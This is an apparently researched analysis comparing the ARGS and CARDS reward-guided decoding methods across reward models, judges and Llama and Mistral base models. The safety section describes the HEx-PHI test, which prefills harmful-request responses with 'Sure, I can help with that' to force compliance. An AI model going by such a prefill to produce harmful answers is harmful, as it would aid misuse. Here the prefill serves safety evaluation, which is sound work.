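On LLaMA-7B, both methods improved the answers according to both reward models. This is good evidence that steering LLaMA-7B did more than exploit the errors of the reward model guiding it. CARDS also kept its lead over ARGS.

On Mistral-7B, ARGS raised the score from the reward model that guided it by 3.80 points but lowered the score from the other reward model by 4.00. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a four-point deficit means people would prefer the unsteered answer 98% of the time. The reward coefficient may have been too high for the Mistral reward model.

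CARDS avoided that loss, but the LLaMA reward model scored it only 0.09 points above the unsteered model, compared with 7.44 under the guide. Much of the 12.49 may therefore reflect features that this particular guide rewards. However, the LLaMA reward model also gave the PPO and DPO versions of Mistral-7B almost the same score as the unsteered one. It may detect bad answers from Mistral-7B but rank decent ones poorly, in which case it could have missed a real improvement from CARDS. GPT-4 also rated CARDS 0.60 points above the unsteered model.

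Li and colleagues caution that scores from a different reward model may be uninformative, because reward models differ slightly in their preferences. Such differences could hardly explain a four-point drop. The second reward model's scores also imply that CARDS would beat ARGS about 98% of the time on Mistral-7B, which matches the paired comparisons. Only the individual GPT-4 and Claude 3 scores don't fit this pattern, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. Reading the ARGS answers would quickly show which measure is wrong.

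### Steering with a smaller reward model

Li and colleagues also steered LLaMA-7B with a reward model of 3 billion parameters:

| Method | Guiding reward | GPT-4 score | Claude 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 0.67 | 3.49 | 4.72 |
| CARDS | 0.80 | 5.48 | 6.26 |

The reward model that guided generation scored the two sets of answers almost equally, but GPT-4 scored them two points apart. Comparing the methods by guiding reward alone would not have shown this difference.

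Li and colleagues present this as strong support for using CARDS with small reward models. But the unsteered LLaMA-7B scored 5.26 with GPT-4 and 6.49 with Claude 3 in the main test, so CARDS gained 0.22 points with one judge and lost 0.23 with the other. Its advantage here is that it did no obvious harm, while ARGS made the answers much worse.

Part of the damage to ARGS may come from a mismatch in how the two models split text into tokens, since the small reward model is based on OpenLLaMA, a separate model family. Li and colleagues found that the quality of ARGS answers falls when the two models have to exchange text instead of tokens. They suspect this happens because a token added by the base model doesn't always add one to the reward model's sequence. If the base model adds "s" to "stain", for example, the reward model may process "stains" as a single token. Such effects should matter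 less for CARDS because it scores whole segments. Li and colleagues don't say whether the mismatch affected this test.

### The disagreement over DPO

DPO is a natural baseline for methods that leave the base model frozen, and Li and colleagues report that CARDS outperforms it. With GPT-4 as the judge, CARDS won or tied 79% of comparisons with DPO on LLaMA-7B and 83% on Mistral-7B. With Claude 3 as the judge, the rates were 83% and 78%.

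Xu and colleagues found the opposite on LLaMA-7B. They used 300 HH-RLHF prompts, answers of up to 128 tokens and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Comparison | Win | Draw | Loss | Score with draws as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS against DPO | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 26.9% |
| CARDS against DPO | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| GenARM against ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| GenARM against CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% | 57.3% |

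The LLMdoctor paper reports a similar result, but it is safer to treat its table and the GenARM paper's as one piece of evidence. Shen and colleagues report scores against DPO of 26.24% for ARGS and 41.55% for CARDS, with GPT-4o as the judge and draws counted as half a win. Their table shares seven pairings with the GenARM paper, and all seven scores are within 1.2 points of the earlier ones. With 300 prompts, chance alone typically shifts such a score by two or three points, so seven new comparisons would rarely match so closely, especially with a different judge and a stated limit of 512 tokens instead of 128.

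Shen and colleagues also describe a version of CARDS that differs from the published one. It uses fixed 16-token segments with 8 candidates for each, and they don't mention the entropy rule. Xu and colleagues give no settings for CARDS, so a poorly chosen reward target could have worsened its results in their test.

How draws are counted explains little of the conflict. Even if draws count as full wins, CARDS scores 46% against DPO in the GenARM paper, far below 79%. The judge is an unlikely cause too, since both groups used GPT-4 with instructions from the ARGS paper. They also started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B.

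The most likely explanation is the difference between the DPO models. Xu and colleagues trained their own on HH-RLHF, while Li and colleagues used a public one. The public model scored barely better than the unsteered LLaMA-7B with GPT-4 as the judge (5.52 against 5.26), and its diversity was much lower (0.499 against 0.704). Claude 3 rated the public DPO version of Mistral-7B below the unsteered model (7.59 against 7.89).

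DPO looks much stronger in the LLMdoctor paper, which gives the same DPO learning rate and beta as the GenARM paper. LLMdoctor scored 93.0% against greedy decoding but only 61.0% against DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those figures imply that DPO would beat greedy decoding about 89% of the time. The DPO model that CARDS beat in its own paper was probably weak, and CARDS lost to a better one elsewhere.

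Both groups' results favor CARDS over ARGS on LLaMA-7B. Xu and colleagues didn't compare the two directly, but they tested both against DPO, which allows an estimate. CARDS scored 41.9%, which is log-odds of log(0.419/0.581) = −0.33, and ARGS scored 26.9%, which is −1.00. The difference of 0.67 corresponds to CARDS beating ARGS 66% of the time. The same calculation using the results against GenARM gives 63%. Both estimates are fairly close to the 73% in the CARDS paper, which counts draws as full wins.

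### Newer base models

Lin and Zhang tested both methods on two newer models from Meta, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They used ARGS-greedy and tuned each method by grid search. Zhang also co-wrote the CARDS paper, but here both methods are baselines for a third, GGRO.

| Test | Llama 8B, unsteered | ARGS | CARDS | Llama 3B, unsteered | ARGS | CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
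| Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 54.0% | 43.1% | 35.6% | 67.8% | 64.8% | 60.5% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 6.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro score (HH-RLHF) | 8.03 | 8.12 | 8.41 | 7.66 | 8.09 | 7.71 |
| Science questions correct (ARC-Challenge) | 84.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Harder questions correct (MMLU-Pro) | 44.1% | 51.4% | 50.3% | 39.5% | 37.3% | 40.1% |

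The clearest difference between the methods is in safety. In the HEx-PHI test, the researchers began each response to a harmful request with "Sure, I can help with that." CARDS gave fewer harmful answers than ARGS on both models, by margins larger than the variation between repeated runs. It refused harmless requests about as rarely as ARGS did, so its advantage didn't come from refusing more requests overall. Its longer segments may help, because a reward model can detect harmful instructions more easily in a phrase or sentence than in one added word.

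Which method gives more helpful answers depends on the model. CARDS led by 0.29 points on the 8B model, and ARGS led by 0.38 on the 3B model. These scores come from 150 prompts, and Lin and Zhang don't report how much the scores vary. The order may have reversed because the reward target was too low on the 3B model, which would let CARDS accept ordinary text. CARDS scored 7.71 on that model, close to the 7.66 it scored without steering.

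On the MMLU-Pro reasoning test, ARGS scored about one point higher than CARDS with the 8B model but nearly three points lower with the 3B model, where it also did worse than no steering. Their scores were close on ARC-Challenge, another reasoning test.

On the 8B model, best-of-64 beat ARGS and CARDS on all five tests, scoring 8.67 for helpfulness and giving harmful answers 34.3% of the time. GGRO gave fewer harmful answers (26.2%) and had the highest helpfulness score (8.75). On the 3B model, GGRO and best-of-64 tied for helpfulness at 8.11, just above ARGS, but best-of-64 gave more harmful answers than either ARGS or CARDS.

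*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested ARGS on four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters: Meta's instruction-tuned 1B model and three base models fine-tuned on example answers. On AdvBench, ARGS reduced harmful answers from 66% to 26% on the fine-tuned 1B model, from 51% to 23% on the 3B model and from 14% to 8% on the 8B model. On all four models, Best-of-64 had a higher guiding reward than ARGS but gave more harmful answers.

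ARGS improved safety but had drawbacks on questions about common misconceptions. Diversity fell on every model, with the largest drop, from 0.85 to 0.53, on the instruction-tuned one. On the 8B model, ARGS raised the share of truthful answers from 62% to 73%, but the share of informative answers fell from 100% to 87%. Some of the gain in truthfulness may therefore come from saying less.

ARGS performed poorly on maths. The instruction-tuned 1B model solved 32% of grade-school problems without steering and 20% with ARGS. On competition problems, its accuracy fell from 27.5% to 7%. The guiding reward also fell, so ARGS failed even to raise the score it was meant to increase. Yuan and colleagues tried reward coefficients from 1 to 6, whereas Lin and Zhang used 0.5 for their reasoning tests. A smaller coefficient might have prevented much of the decline.

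Yuan and colleagues didn't include CARDS in their main tests, but their rejection-sampling baseline uses the same acceptance formula and rising threshold. They class the baseline as a method that judges whole responses, so it is only a rough stand-in for CARDS. It gave harmful answers more often than ARGS on the fine-tuned 1B and 3B models (50% and 40%) and less often on the 8B model (6%). It also kept more diversity than ARGS on all four models and did better at maths, though still worse than no steering.

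### Larger models and longer answers

The LLaMA-7B results may overstate what steering can add to a current model, because LLaMA-7B dates from 2023 and complies with almost any request. Llama 3.1 8B already scored 8.03 out of 10 for helpfulness without steering, which leaves less room for either method to improve it. There may be nothing left to gain on ordinary harmful requests. The instruction-tuned 1B model that Yuan and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to about four of the 520 AdvBench requests without steering and to one with ARGS. Safety differences on such models show up mainly under attack, as in the HEx-PHI test. When Lin and Zhang ran CARDS on Qwen3-8B under the same attack, harmful answers fell from 25% to 18%. They used only 100 prompts, so the drop could be chance, and they didn't test ARGS.

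None of these tests compares ARGS and CARDS on a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues tested ARGS, but not CARDS, on Tulu 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, and GenARM beat ARGS at every size.

Steering might also degrade long responses, since ARGS produced gibberish on Tulu 2 until Xu and colleagues reduced its reward coefficient. In Lin and Zhang's reasoning tests, which allowed 1,024 tokens, both methods still beat the unsteered 8B model. But those tests check only the final answer, so a response could ramble or repeat itself and still count as correct. The results show that steering can leave long reasoning intact, but they provide little evidence about the quality of a long letter or essay.
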